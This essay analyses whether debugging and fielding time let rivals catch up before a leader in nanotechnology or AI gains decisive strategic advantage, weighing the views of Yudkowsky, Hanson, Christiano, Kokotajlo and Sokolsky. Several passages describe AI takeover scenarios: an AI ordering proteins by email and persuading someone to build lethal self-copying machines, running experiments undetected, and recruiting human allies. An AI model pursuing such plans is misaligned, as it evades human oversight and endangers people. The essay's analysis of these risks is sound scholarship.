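# Does trial-and-error engineering limit how fast a new technology can bring decisive dominance?

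## What decisive dominance is and why engineering bears on it

Decisive dominance is an advantage so large that whoever holds it can override every rival. The holder might be a state, an alliance, a company or, in some accounts, an AI system. Writers on advanced technology have argued since the 1980s about whether a single breakthrough could produce it, and part of that argument concerns engineering. The first versions of new machines are usually unreliable, and their makers improve them by running them, watching them fail and repairing them. If that work takes years, rivals have time to catch up.

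The literature usually calls decisive dominance a "decisive strategic advantage", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for the holder "to achieve complete world domination". In *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for a reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) separates Bostrom's question of whether a project attains the advantage from his question of whether it then uses the advantage to set up a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the major problems of global coordination. Engineering bears mainly on whether anyone attains the advantage.

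Mateusz, writing in 2025 at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, points out that being "merely much more powerful" is not enough for complete domination. The United States was stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq by every measure, and in his judgement it failed in all three. His most extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have violently repelled every attempt at contact with stone-age tools. He concedes that industrial states have little to gain there and would find taking the island by force morally unacceptable, so the case reflects their willingness more than their power. Something similar is true of the wars. But the cases do show that a definition of dominance has to include the losses and moral harm involved in using an advantage, since a state that will not accept them cannot use its advantage to override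 others.

*Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, adds that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the era. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every attack that others can mount, now or later.

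### A jump, a lead and dominance

Arguments about breakthroughs often conflate jumps, leads and dominance, which don't always occur together. A jump is a sudden, large rise in what a technology can do. A discontinuity is a jump in a measured capability equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. A lead is a gap between one group and the next. Dominance is the power to override everyone else.

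A jump need not give anyone a lead, because the inventor may publish or sell the improvement to everyone else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's summary, thinks this is what normally happens. He argues that a technology becomes more useful the more widely people use it, so a small group will usually sell or lease what it has. Even in wartime, he expects coalitions to share technology until at most a handful of factions remain. Grace similarly argues that the copies of one AI system could together outperform the rest of humanity without dominating anyone, because different owners would control them. A lead can also arise without a jump if one project grows faster than the others for long enough.

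A lead does not by itself amount to dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will have "a decisive military advantage". But he allows that with most technologies, such as stealth or hypersonic missiles, a country can fall behind and make up for it elsewhere. Mateusz describes positions between a lead and dominance. The United States could be able to win a war against all of BRICS, the bloc that includes China and Russia, but only with sizable losses, or it could bargain from strength without being able to dictate terms.

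Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would bring its output to ten trillion dollars, which he noted is still a modest fraction of the world's total. One reader replied that a project need not outproduce the world if it could overpower the world's armies or steal what it needed. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold rise would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments would be more likely to seize a rich firm's assets than the reverse. His figures measure economic output, though, and a weapon that no one could counter might matter more than how much its maker produces.

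### Molecular nanotechnology and the origin of the question

The question took shape in debates about molecular nanotechnology, a form of manufacturing that K. Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s. Machines would build things by placing individual molecules and bonding them through physical force. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) recounts that in 1986 Drexler described an "assembler": a factory smaller than a living cell that could build copies of itself, with conveyor belts inside and arms outside. Drexler cautioned that assemblers could not make everything that could exist, and they remain a proposal.

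Strategists took notice of nanotechnology because assemblers would be able to copy themselves. A factory that builds factories can double its capacity at every round, so the first country with a working assembler might soon have an enormous arsenal. In a statement published by Edge, Drexler called the technologies that would follow "economically and strategically decisive". According to a book by Ed Regis that Anissimov quotes, Drexler reasoned that the first nation to develop nanotechnology would become the world's dominant power, and that it should therefore be a democracy. The essay *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel* draws a parallel with the Spanish victory of 1532, when 169 men under Francisco Pizarro overwhelmed an Inca army of 80,000 in a day. Vandermolen (2006), a US Navy officer, wrote of whole new classes of weapons in *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security*, published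 in *Air & Space Power Journal*.

Others doubted that the first nation would get so far ahead. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1990s conference paper, the physicist Mark Gubrud mocked the assumption that superweapons will "work without a hitch" while the enemy behaves as expected and never catches up. He thought it most reasonable to expect several powers to acquire the technology at about the same time.

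AI gradually became the main example. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in 2008. Even Yudkowsky, the more alarmed of the two, granted in *Total Nano Domination* that a week's lead in self-copying machines might be far too short to bring decisive dominance, because their owner would still have to design and debug the weapons. Bostrom's book followed in 2014. In 2024, Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, recommended that the United States or a coalition of democracies secure such an advantage, which Amodei called "robust military superiority".

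### Lead time and fielding time

Yudkowsky's remark about the week compares two durations, lead time and fielding time. Lead time is the time between the first group getting a working version and the next group getting one. Fielding time is the time from the first working version to reliable use in decisive numbers, including debugging, production and training. A lead brings dominance only if it is longer than the fielding time, unless the leader can stop its rivals sooner.

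Suppose that country A gets a new weapon to work in January and country B does the same a year later. If fielding takes six months, A has a reliable arsenal by July, six months before B has a working prototype. If fielding takes three years, B's first version works two years before A is ready, and B can use that time to debug its own weapon, study A's mistakes and prepare defences.

In the three-year case, if B also needs three years, it still finishes a year after A. The comparison is therefore too strict where a half-finished weapon is worthless. This matters less when A's aim is complete domination, because B can prevent that without matching A. B needs only enough working equipment to deter conquest, and it may well build it faster than A did if it can copy a known design.

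Older weapons can keep a lead from becoming decisive in the same way. Gubrud argued that nuclear weapons would keep deterring attack until nanotechnology had reached "a very refined state of development". On that view, A's fielding time lasts until its new weapons can neutralise a large nuclear arsenal, which could be long after A has a great many of those weapons.

He also argued that leads are likely to be short, because the cost of developing such a technology probably falls steeply over time. A country that pays for a crash programme therefore gains only a small head start over countries that could not afford one. The winner would have at most a few years to decide whether to impose a world order. Bostrom's table of past technology races shows similar gaps, from a few months to a few years.

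The exception for stopping rivals applies to both sides. A leader with a handful of crude machines might sabotage or bomb competing projects to lengthen its lead, but rivals may strike first. Mateusz thinks that in extreme circumstances China might attack to stop the United States from gaining such power if it expected the United States to be close. Gubrud foresaw the same pressure to strike first among nations armed with nanotechnology. The longer the technology takes to field, the longer rivals know it is coming while the leader cannot yet use it.

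### From a first working version to a fielded one

A prototype shows that something can work, often only for the people who built it. To become a decisive weapon, it has to work repeatedly, in bad conditions, for users who did not design it. It must also be available in quantity, which may mean building new factories first, and its users need training, spare parts, fuel and ammunition.

The US Army has made three attempts over eight years to acquire augmented-reality headgear for close combat, and has yet to field an operational capability. This is according to *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO puts the average time to deliver a capability at over 12 years for the costliest US weapon programmes. Even the Department of Defense's current faster routes for prototyping and fielding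 allow five years.

Those figures overstate fielding time in the sense used above. They count from the start of a programme, which usually comes well before anything works, and they describe a peacetime bureaucracy with no enemy close to catching up. A country that believed world power was at stake would move faster, but it would have to move much faster to fit twelve years of work, or even five, into a lead of a few months.

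Reliability is harder to plan for than factories or training courses, because nobody knows at the outset which faults a system has. Debugging is the work of finding and removing faults that appear only when someone runs the system. Thomas Edison described it in an 1878 letter, reprinted in *Thomas Edison* (Wills, 2019), soon after he began work on electric lighting. He wrote that the idea arrives "with a burst". Then parts fail one after another, the "bugs" appear, and "months of intense watching, study and labour" follow before the inventor knows whether he has a commercial success.

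A trial is any run that can reveal whether a system, or part of it, works. In *The Problem-Solving Process*, Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, describes a cycle that developers typically repeat many times. They conceive a solution, build a prototype of it and of the setting in which people will use it, run it, and analyse what went wrong. They learn something new from the error and use it in the next design, so they cannot run all the rounds at once. Debugging time therefore depends on how many rounds a system needs and how long each one takes.

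Designers can't avoid every problem by thinking harder at the start, partly because the place of use differs from the laboratory. In *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, von Hippel and Tyre (1995) note that software often has unanticipated bugs on first use, and that machines which ran very well in development promptly fail on the factory floor. To see how people deal with this, they traced 27 problems that affected two new production machines after the machines went into use.

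Sometimes, too, no theory exists that could predict the fault. After a failure with his automatic telegraph in 1873, Edison invented a variable resistor made of carbon granules. It did not work as he intended, because the granules were sensitive to vibration. He later built the carbon microphone, which relied on that sensitivity, and most telephones used one for the next century. Wills concludes that trial and error is efficient where theory is missing. He also holds that the more successful an innovation is, the more it has failed along the way. Edison is a favorable example for Wills's argument, because he preferred to work by trial and error. Where theory is good, a designer can find many faults on paper, and von Hippel's cycle allows for virtual as well as physical prototypes.

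Some writers hold that any radically new technology needs so much debugging that rivals will catch up before its inventor can dominate them. Others reply that the leader doesn't need a sudden jump, because a lasting or growing lead can last longer than it takes to field the technology. Still others argue that better design, through theory, simulation or greater intelligence, can replace most trials, so that even a short lead is long enough to field the technology.

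## The case that engineering difficulty prevents sudden dominance

Writers have made the case that debugging gives rivals time to catch up in scattered essays and online debates, first about nanotechnology and later about AI. Put together in its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. New machines gain power by degrees, so several groups have weaker versions before any group has a decisive one.
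2. Designing and debugging the decisive version takes many rounds of trial, and neither money nor intelligence shortens them much.
3. The leader needs suppliers, tools and discoveries from outside, and its rivals can use most of the same ones.
4. The nearest rivals are only months or a few years behind, which is less time than the debugging takes.
5. Existing weapons deter the leader until its new ones are mature.

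If all of this holds, rivals will have their own working version of the technology, or at least an adequate defence, before the leader can overpower them.

The argument depends most on the claim about debugging. In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky imagines sending a modern computer full of software back to 1950. He guesses that even the Soviet Union could not use it to take over the world, because computing relies on a supply chain of chip factories. He then imagines sending back a nanofactory that can copy itself, with a library of finished designs for things like fusion generators and surveillance bacteria. He thinks its owner might succeed. If the owner failed, he writes, it would be because they were slow to develop new designs and apply the existing ones, since factories would no longer be scarce.

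Even though that owner has had an enormous jump, needs no suppliers and has no rival with anything similar, the speed of design work still decides the outcome. The premise about deterrence also depends on debugging, since new weapons stay immature while their makers are still finding faults in them.

### Partial self-copying and hidden faults

Yudkowsky cites a calculation by Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, that some self-copying machines could spread through the Earth in two days. Even at that speed, a group with only a week's lead would still have to design its weapons, unless others had already published fully debugged designs that a private nanofactory could build.

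He also doubts that a race to build such machines would have a clear finish. A factory can make 25%, 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. If 25 countries are racing and sharing some of their results, no country will suddenly have self-copying machines while the others have nothing. By the time one country's machines can copy themselves from materials in the environment, many other countries will have machines that copy themselves from prepared feedstock. These countries will all still have nuclear missiles, which deter attack with crude nanotechnology.

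The last percent could matter more than this suggests, though. Suppose that each new factory needs one bought chip and that suppliers deliver a thousand chips a month. The country can then add only a thousand factories a month, however fast the factories could otherwise copy themselves. Learning to make the chip too might be a small technical step, but it would remove that limit and let capacity double again and again. Partial self-copying guarantees that rivals have something, but the leader could still pull far ahead of them in quantity. The work of designing things worth building and getting them to function would still hold the leader back.

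Yudkowsky gives the difficulty of engineering as his main reason for taking a gradual ascent seriously. He expected design and engineering to remain hard "even after all manufacturing is solved". When he read *Nanosystems*, Drexler's technical book on molecular machines, he found its assumptions properly conservative except on debugging. Drexler assumed that when a component fails, it does so visibly, immediately and without side effects.

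If parts did fail like that, fixing each fault would take little more than a spare part. A part that fails silently is much worse, because it passes its error to its neighbours and someone has to trace the trouble back from wherever it later appears. Every copy also inherits any fault in the design, so faults multiply as fast as the machines do. Yudkowsky draws a comparison with computers, where people control every bit but it still takes millions of programmers to make the bits do something useful.

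He conceded only that he was willing to believe in a gradual path, and he warned that the story joins many specific details, any of which could be wrong. In a later exchange with Hanson, he sorted technologies by how steeply they reward a leader and thought nanotechnology probably belonged in the middle. In that group, no one dominates as long as the participants share what they learn, but if they stop, one of them pulls ahead through compounding gains and dominates the rest. So on his account, engineering difficulty prevents dominance only while that sharing continues, and he thinks the obstacle disappears once machines do the research.

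### Dependence on the wider economy

Hanson addressed how much a leader can do alone in *Dreams of Autarky*, written in 1999 and reposted during the 2008 debate. He argued that futurists expect far too much self-sufficiency. Living cells make most of what they need, as did the small tribes in which people evolved, and he suspects that people picture the future the same way. Space enthusiasts, for example, imagine colonies that supply nearly all their own mass and energy, but hardly anyone wants to build such colonies under the sea or in Antarctica, where it would be easier.

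Hanson argued that Drexler's factory would need to control individual atoms and automate all of manufacturing inside one device, including quality control, waste management and recovery from errors. He thought this would take artificial intelligence far beyond anything that existed. He also argued that innovation in each part of the world depends on advances in all the others, so a group can take over only if its own field is both immensely powerful and able to progress on its own discoveries. He granted that small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but said that connected groups are too, and that they remain far ahead.

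A group seeking dominance can keep buying from the world economy, but then its suppliers can refuse to sell and its rivals can buy the same things. If it withdraws to protect its secrets, it has to repeat the debugging that its suppliers had already done on every tool and material it used to buy.

Yudkowsky answered that a typical computer does its hard calculations on its own chips, even though sending information is very cheap and distant specialised processors could do many tasks faster. Local production can evidently win even where trade costs almost nothing. He admitted that this proves nothing about nanotechnology, and he agreed that automation would probably increase gradually, as it has in DNA sequencing. Hanson replied that automation doesn't require self-sufficiency, because different groups could each automate one stage of production and ship parts to one another.

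Hanson's argument is strongest when the group seeking dominance is a small team or a single company. It is weaker for a large state or an alliance, which may already contain most of the suppliers it needs and can order them to cooperate. A state can't control foreign discoveries, but it may be able to do without them during a short race.

Hanson's other objection is about speed. In *Stuck In Throat*, posted three days after Yudkowsky's essay, he summarised Yudkowsky's view of AI and said he found it hardest to believe that a system could go from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week, perhaps doubling in an hour. His reason was that this timescale is so much shorter than the usual leads between teams and the time they take to react.

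The faster capability grows, the larger the advantage from a given lead in time. If capability doubles every year, a team with a three-month lead is about 19% ahead. If it doubles every hour, a team with a one-day lead is ahead by a factor of nearly 17 million. Hanson expected something like the slower case because of earlier growth rates, the trends of the time and the opinions of most AI researchers he had spoken to. He accepted that a better design can make a system improve faster, but doubted that people would soon find designs that made so large a difference. These are reasons to think explosive growth is unlikely, but they leave open what would follow if it happened.

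### The slightly worse version that comes first

The best-known defence of the premise that power arrives gradually is Christiano's (2018) essay about AI, *Takeoff speeds*. Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will usually build the worse version first. If the finished system would transform the world, the slightly worse one should produce nearly as much economic growth and military power.

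Christiano applied this to decisive dominance. Suppose a project can raise the money to build an AI system capable of taking over the world. It would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier, build a weaker system and collect the profits. A military rival could have done the same, gained a large advantage sooner and used it to seize the project's assets. From this idea, he predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Output currently takes about 25 years to double, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander's (2022) account of the dispute that followed.

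In a transcript of part of that dispute, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argue about whether early versions of a technology have early effects. Yudkowsky grants that there is always some precursor. An hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost did. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower. He also knows of no cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin, had 95% of its ideas, and handled a tenth as many transactions.

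A small change to a nuclear pile can have a large effect because it compounds with each generation of neutrons. Each neutron produces, on average, some number of neutrons in the next generation. That number could be 0.999 in one pile and 1.001 in another with nearly identical engineering. Over 10,000 generations, the neutron population would shrink to about 1/22,000 of its original size in the first pile and grow about 22,000-fold in the second.

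Christiano replies that jumps happen mostly where few people have been trying. Programs that play the board game Go, for example, improved abruptly when DeepMind, a large AI laboratory, assigned a team to a problem that individual programmers had been working on. In a field that has received hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, competitors have already taken the easy gains, so it is hard for anyone to get far ahead. Alexander imagines a company that has never had a sales department. On the day it opens one, its sales leap from almost nothing to millions of units, but only because management had neglected something obvious for years.

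Even if an early version is powerful, it may be expensive. A commenter on *Foom and doom 1*, an essay about sudden AI progress, predicts that someone will use a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligent system on a single gaming chip. If so, rich organisations would have the technology before a small group could surprise them with it.

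Christiano has the stronger argument for crowded fields, though Alexander reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Yudkowsky's examples show that a slightly worse or slightly earlier version of a technology can be much less powerful, but they don't show that crossing a threshold brings dominance. The pile in Chicago sustained a nuclear reaction in December 1942, but the bomb took another two and a half years of engineering.

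### The timelines in *Contra EY*

Nikita Sokolsky's *Contra EY* (2022) looked to the history of invention for a figure on how long the engineering takes. "EY" is Yudkowsky, who had just published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In one of his scenarios, an AI system orders proteins by email from commercial laboratories and persuades someone to mix them. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds lethal self-copying machines. Sokolsky objected that the plan assumes every step will work without trial and error. Until the machines existed, the system would depend on people to carry out its experiments.

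Sokolsky sets aside some famously quick projects because they rested on decades of earlier work. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made the first batch of its Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. He gets much longer times for technologies with little to build on. Light-emitting diodes took at least 30 years to become useful for commercial lighting, and digital photography took about 30 years to overtake film. The times for four of his other cases change if they are measured between different dates.

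| Technology | Sokolsky's count for the new technology | Another count |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 27 years, from the Wright brothers' first work to mass production | 15 years, from their first flight to the end of a war that used 200,000 aircraft |
| Submarines | 63 years, from the *Nautilus* of 1800 to the *Hunley* of 1863, which could sink a warship | 3.2 years to launch the first nuclear submarine |
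| Atomic bomb | 40 years, from Einstein's relativity paper to Hiroshima | Under 7 years, from the discovery of fission to Hiroshima |
| mRNA vaccines | 36 years, from the first synthesis in 1984 to mass production | 45 days, from the virus's sequence to Moderna's first batch |

Sokolsky concludes that even a vastly superhuman AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human labour. The table doesn't support a number that firm. When Einstein published his paper in 1905, nobody was trying to build an atomic bomb or knew of a reaction that could power one. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938, and less than seven years later the United States had used two bombs. Several people who replied to *Contra EY* also objected to the dates. One thought that submarine development had stalled for lack of pressure, and that the count should begin when people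 deliberately resumed work on the problem. Another wondered how much of the 36 years for mRNA vaccines had passed because nobody had a use for them. The figure of 200,000 aircraft also comes from someone who replied, pointing out that workshops built aeroplanes in huge numbers before mass production began.

The end dates also vary, from a first sinking to a fall in the price of cameras. Alexander calls this sort of argument "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparisons that suit it and has enough to choose from to get the result it wants.

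Sokolsky's lists of fast and slow projects both include aircraft, submarines and mRNA vaccines. Projects were slow when the product was the first of its kind and fast when it came out of a mature field. He has good reason to group molecular machines with the Wright brothers' airplane, as the first of their kind. A decisive weapon from a mature field might take only months to build, but rivals would probably know that field almost as well as the leader did.

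The argument depends on fielding time, which begins with the first working version, but most of Sokolsky's counts begin earlier. By fielding time, aircraft took about 15 years to reach decisive numbers, far longer than the leads of a few months to a few years in Bostrom's table of past races. The atomic bomb went from its first test to its first use in three weeks. Averaging the two into a 30-year rule hides the fact that aircraft fit the argument very well and the bomb doesn't.

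### How long one trial takes

The length of a single round of testing is a more useful clue. *Contra EY* quotes a commenter, anonymousaisafety, on what would happen if an AI system tried to take over existing factories. No factory runs entirely without people. Even a highly automated one makes a specific set of products, needs physical changes to make anything else, and relies on workers to bring in materials and to test or assemble the results. Making a new computer chip from raw material takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks.

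At that pace, ten sequential rounds would take about two and a half to five years, compared with ten weeks if each round took a week. The commenter could easily imagine a superintelligent system cutting the production time to ten weeks, or perhaps even one, but it would first have to design and install faster machines, which also takes time. Sokolsky also points to the supply chain. Making a common pencil involves logging equipment, railways, graphite from Sri Lanka and the labour of tens of millions of people, and anyone who wanted to do without those people would have to replace all of it.

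The most persuasive replies accept that trials are necessary but question how slow they must be. One reader agreed that an AI would need a great deal of trial and error to develop a major new technology, but saw no reason for it to go at a human pace. With human cooperation, it should work considerably faster than ordinary research does. Having to work in secret could seriously constrain it. A comment on *We will be around in 30 years*, a similar post, explains that the system would have to run many physical experiments undetected and then get its plan right on the first try. A government hiding a weapons programme faces some of the same difficulty, because large tests, which reveal more than small ones, are hard to conceal.

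Another reader of *Contra EY* expected much of the building to be finished before such an AI exists, because people may already have made fully automated factories and capable robots for their own purposes. Like the published weapon designs in Yudkowsky's example, these machines would give the leader the benefit of debugging done by the rest of the world.

Others argued that a designer can avoid faults by choosing predictable designs. If the energy needed to break a chemical bond varies by 5% for complicated reasons, a machine can apply 10% more than the usual amount without anyone understanding why it varies. This is sound engineering practice, and it reduces the number of trials. But it works only for variations the designer knows about, and debugging deals mostly with faults no one expected.

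People still cannot build large, complex software without a lot of trial and error. One commenter noted that almost every software failure, from a broken test to a company-wide outage, looks in retrospect like something a smarter person would have avoided, which suggests that greater intelligence could replace many trials. The commenter thought that with new physical systems, too, someone tends to work out how engineers could have foreseen the result, but that it may be a physicist a few decades later.

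## The case that a leader can dominate without a sudden jump

Even if engineers have to improve every new machine slowly and in small steps, one group could take each step first and stay far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Its rivals would always have roughly the technology it had a few years earlier. Whether they could still defend themselves would depend on how much the leader's weapons improve in those years.

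The best-known version of this argument is *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019). In a "soft takeoff", AI speeds up progress gradually and across many projects. Christiano had said that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and people often cited him to argue that no single project could get far ahead. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's description but still gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would become able to take over the world.

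### Thirty years of progress in three

Kokotajlo uses the Elo system, which ranks chess players, to compare armies. A player with 400 more points than an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had roughly that advantage over the entire world of 1910. He thinks that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years before. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860, and their replacements were obsolete about a decade later.

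No state ever had such a lead, because the great powers stayed close together and kept one another in check. But 30 years of progress would take only three years at ten times the speed, and less than four months at a hundred times. Kokotajlo thinks leads of that length are fairly common between technology projects today, so a lead that would have mattered little in 1900 might become decisive.

Aschenbrenner similarly writes in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. He imagines armies going from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic fighters and nuclear weapons a couple of years later.

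The forces in both comparisons, the German army of 1939 and the coalition of 1991, already had tested weapons and trained crews. An AI project three years ahead in research has neither until somebody builds the weapons and gets them to work. One reader noted that Kokotajlo's essay compares countries but applies the result to companies. An aircraft maker sent 30 years into the past would lack its suppliers, as Yudkowsky's computer would in 1950. If it shared its designs with its government, the country would still need time to build the planes, and other countries could steal the designs in the meantime.

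Another reader doubted that Germany would have won, arguing that the industry of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel and steel of the quality the German army needed, so its tanks would have run out of petrol. Kokotajlo answered that Germany could have conquered western Europe first, or reorganised its economy within a year or two. When the reader gave more detail, Kokotajlo conceded that the reader might be right. He had said at the outset that he was not a historian, and the figure of 30 years is best taken as a guess.

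It is also a guess about countries that were already a large part of the world. A third reader pointed out that a project spending a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match the rest. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés had less than 1/100,000 of the region's income when he landed in Mexico, yet ruled it three years later. Readers of Grace's summary had already argued over the Spanish conquests, some noting that local rebels joined the Spanish in large numbers and that European diseases killed many of their opponents. Kokotajlo thought an AI system could find human allies in the same way. He may be right, but the rebels' help makes the conquest weak evidence for how much a technical lead is worth by itself.

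### Whether a leader can afford to hoard

To stay ahead, the leader has to stop its discoveries from spreading. Kokotajlo imagines several projects that each choose whether to publish their innovations or keep them private. Every project can use its own private innovations and all the public ones. If there are 1,000 public innovations, and the leader has 100 private ones while the runner-up has 60, the leader can use 1,100 and the runner-up 1,060. The leader therefore doesn't need to invent faster than the rest of the world combined, which is what Kokotajlo's opponents thought dominance would require.

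Innovations spread to rivals through leaks, spying and sales. Kokotajlo expected spying to increase much less than the pace of research, since it still depends on people working their way into organisations. He also thought that a project could survive for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government instead of sales. When he wrote, DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing its parent about a billion dollars a year. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo blamed this on the difficulty of sealing off an entire economy, which leaks far more than one project.

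In the scenario he sketches, the leading companies "go quiet" early on, still using public research but no longer publishing their own. The best of them starts a year ahead, and spying, leaks and sales reduce its lead to six months. He equates six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, however, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. At the slower end, the lead is far short of the 30 years his argument depends on.

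Christiano objected in the comments that hoarding is expensive. A company lets others use its technology in exchange for money, which it spends on developing more. A project that refuses to sell will have less technology and computing power than its normal competitors. If its inventions made it far more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world by selling products.

Hoarding sets a project back more when the economy grows faster. Suppose the companies that sell double in size every year, while the project that hoards has a fixed grant. After three years, the project's size relative to those companies is one eighth of what it was. Kokotajlo came to accept much of this. He wrote that in an economy growing that fast, the people who could afford to fund such a project one year would be paupers the next, compared with the people who could fund it then.

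A leader that hoards a technology also gets fewer trials of it. Customers run a product in more places and conditions than its makers can, and they report what goes wrong. If the project is secret, the leader has to find those faults in its own tests or discover them in a war.

A leader might avoid some of these drawbacks by selling services without revealing how they work. One reader gave the example of Google, which lets people use its search engine but keeps its algorithms secret. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could instead tax the whole economy and give the money to a secret project, whose budget would grow as fast as the economy.

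Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He doubted that a company could do it. To have more computing power than everyone else, a project would already need a large fraction of the world's spending, and he thought it should then be called a coalition of states. So he and Kokotajlo disagreed mostly about how large the leader would have to be, and Kokotajlo's case is much stronger for a state than for a company.

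Rivals can also join forces. Kokotajlo thought this unlikely to stop the leader, because the second to tenth strongest states could usually together defeat the strongest one but rarely try. A large coalition would also leak more secrets to the leader than the leader leaked to it. Christiano replied that protection from spies is rarely worth the loss of trade, and that a leader who can't steal its rivals' technology has to buy it, as they do.

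### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo later found a more basic mistake in his own argument, which none of his critics had noticed. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, as he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage).

Suppose the leader has 90 ideas its nearest rival lacks, and the rival discovers 30 ideas a year. The rival is three years behind. If progress then speeds up tenfold, the rival discovers 300 ideas a year and can find the missing 90 in less than four months. To remain three years ahead, the leader would need 900 ideas the rival lacks.

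Whether a leader can dominate without a sudden jump depends on where its progress comes from. If every project keeps its ideas to itself, each one speeds up because of its own earlier discoveries. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. If the leader instead makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The leader gains a little distance, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

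On this account, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been during the twentieth century. Kokotajlo said that his main argument had been overturned and that correcting it led to nearly the opposite conclusion. The more projects share in the acceleration, the harder it is for any one of them to keep a lead.

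Kokotajlo still held that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common and would probably be decisive if they lasted. He also thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a company to dominate. One reader suggested that theft and spying might speed up less than research, which would make ideas easier to hoard than in the past. Kokotajlo agreed, but he wasn't sure that this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

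### When testing does not speed up

The correction is about lead time, but acceleration can also change fielding time. Suppose a leader is 36 months ahead and needs 24 months to field its weapon: 6 for further design, 12 for testing and 6 for production. It will field the weapon a year before its rival has a first working version.

| What happens to the pace of work | Lead time (months) | Fielding time (months) | Lead time divided by fielding time |
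|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 36 | 24 | 1.5 |
| Research, testing and production all run ten times faster | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Research and production run ten times faster, but testing does not | 3.6 | 13.2 | 0.27 |
| Everything runs ten times faster, but the leader stays 36 months ahead | 36 | 2.4 | 15 |

If everything speeds up equally, the contest plays out the same way in less time. If testing keeps its old pace while everything else speeds up, a lead that was long enough becomes far too short, and the rival has a working version more than nine months before the leader's weapon is ready. The last row, which describes projects that share nothing, is close to what Kokotajlo's original argument assumed.

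The third row assumes that the rival is behind only in research. If testing made up half of its 36-month delay, the delay would fall to 19.8 months instead of 3.6, and the ratio would be 1.5 again. So slow testing hurts the leader when testing makes up a larger share of the leader's remaining work than of the rival's delay. That is likely when the rival can copy a design the leader has already tested.

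There are good reasons to expect progress to speed up more in some technologies than in others. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that if AI systems took over the research that improves AI, software could progress especially rapidly because physical manufacturing would not limit it. Most weapons, by contrast, have to be manufactured and tested in the physical world. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* argues that computers are far from the physical limits on their processing speed, while communication and sensing have already reached theirs. Faster computers can shorten the planning and analysis of a missile test, but not the missile's flight.

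The same paper warns that speed can reduce safety when agents are competing. A leader whose research is ahead of its testing will be tempted to skip trials and field weapons it doesn't fully understand. Alexander describes an extreme case in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* on Astral Codex Ten. If an AI system went from slightly above human ability to almost unlimited power overnight, its makers would have no chance to debug one version before the next replaced it, and they would win the race with a system they could not control.

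### How long past leaders stayed ahead

The best-known Cold War races fit the gaps of a few months to a few years that Grace reports from Bostrom's table. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in October 1957, and the United States followed within four months. The first Soviet astronaut flew about three weeks before the first American. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States.

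These dates mark when something first worked, so the leads they show don't include the time needed to field it. Aircraft and Pentagon programmes took so long to field that leads of this length would rarely be enough at the ordinary pace of progress.

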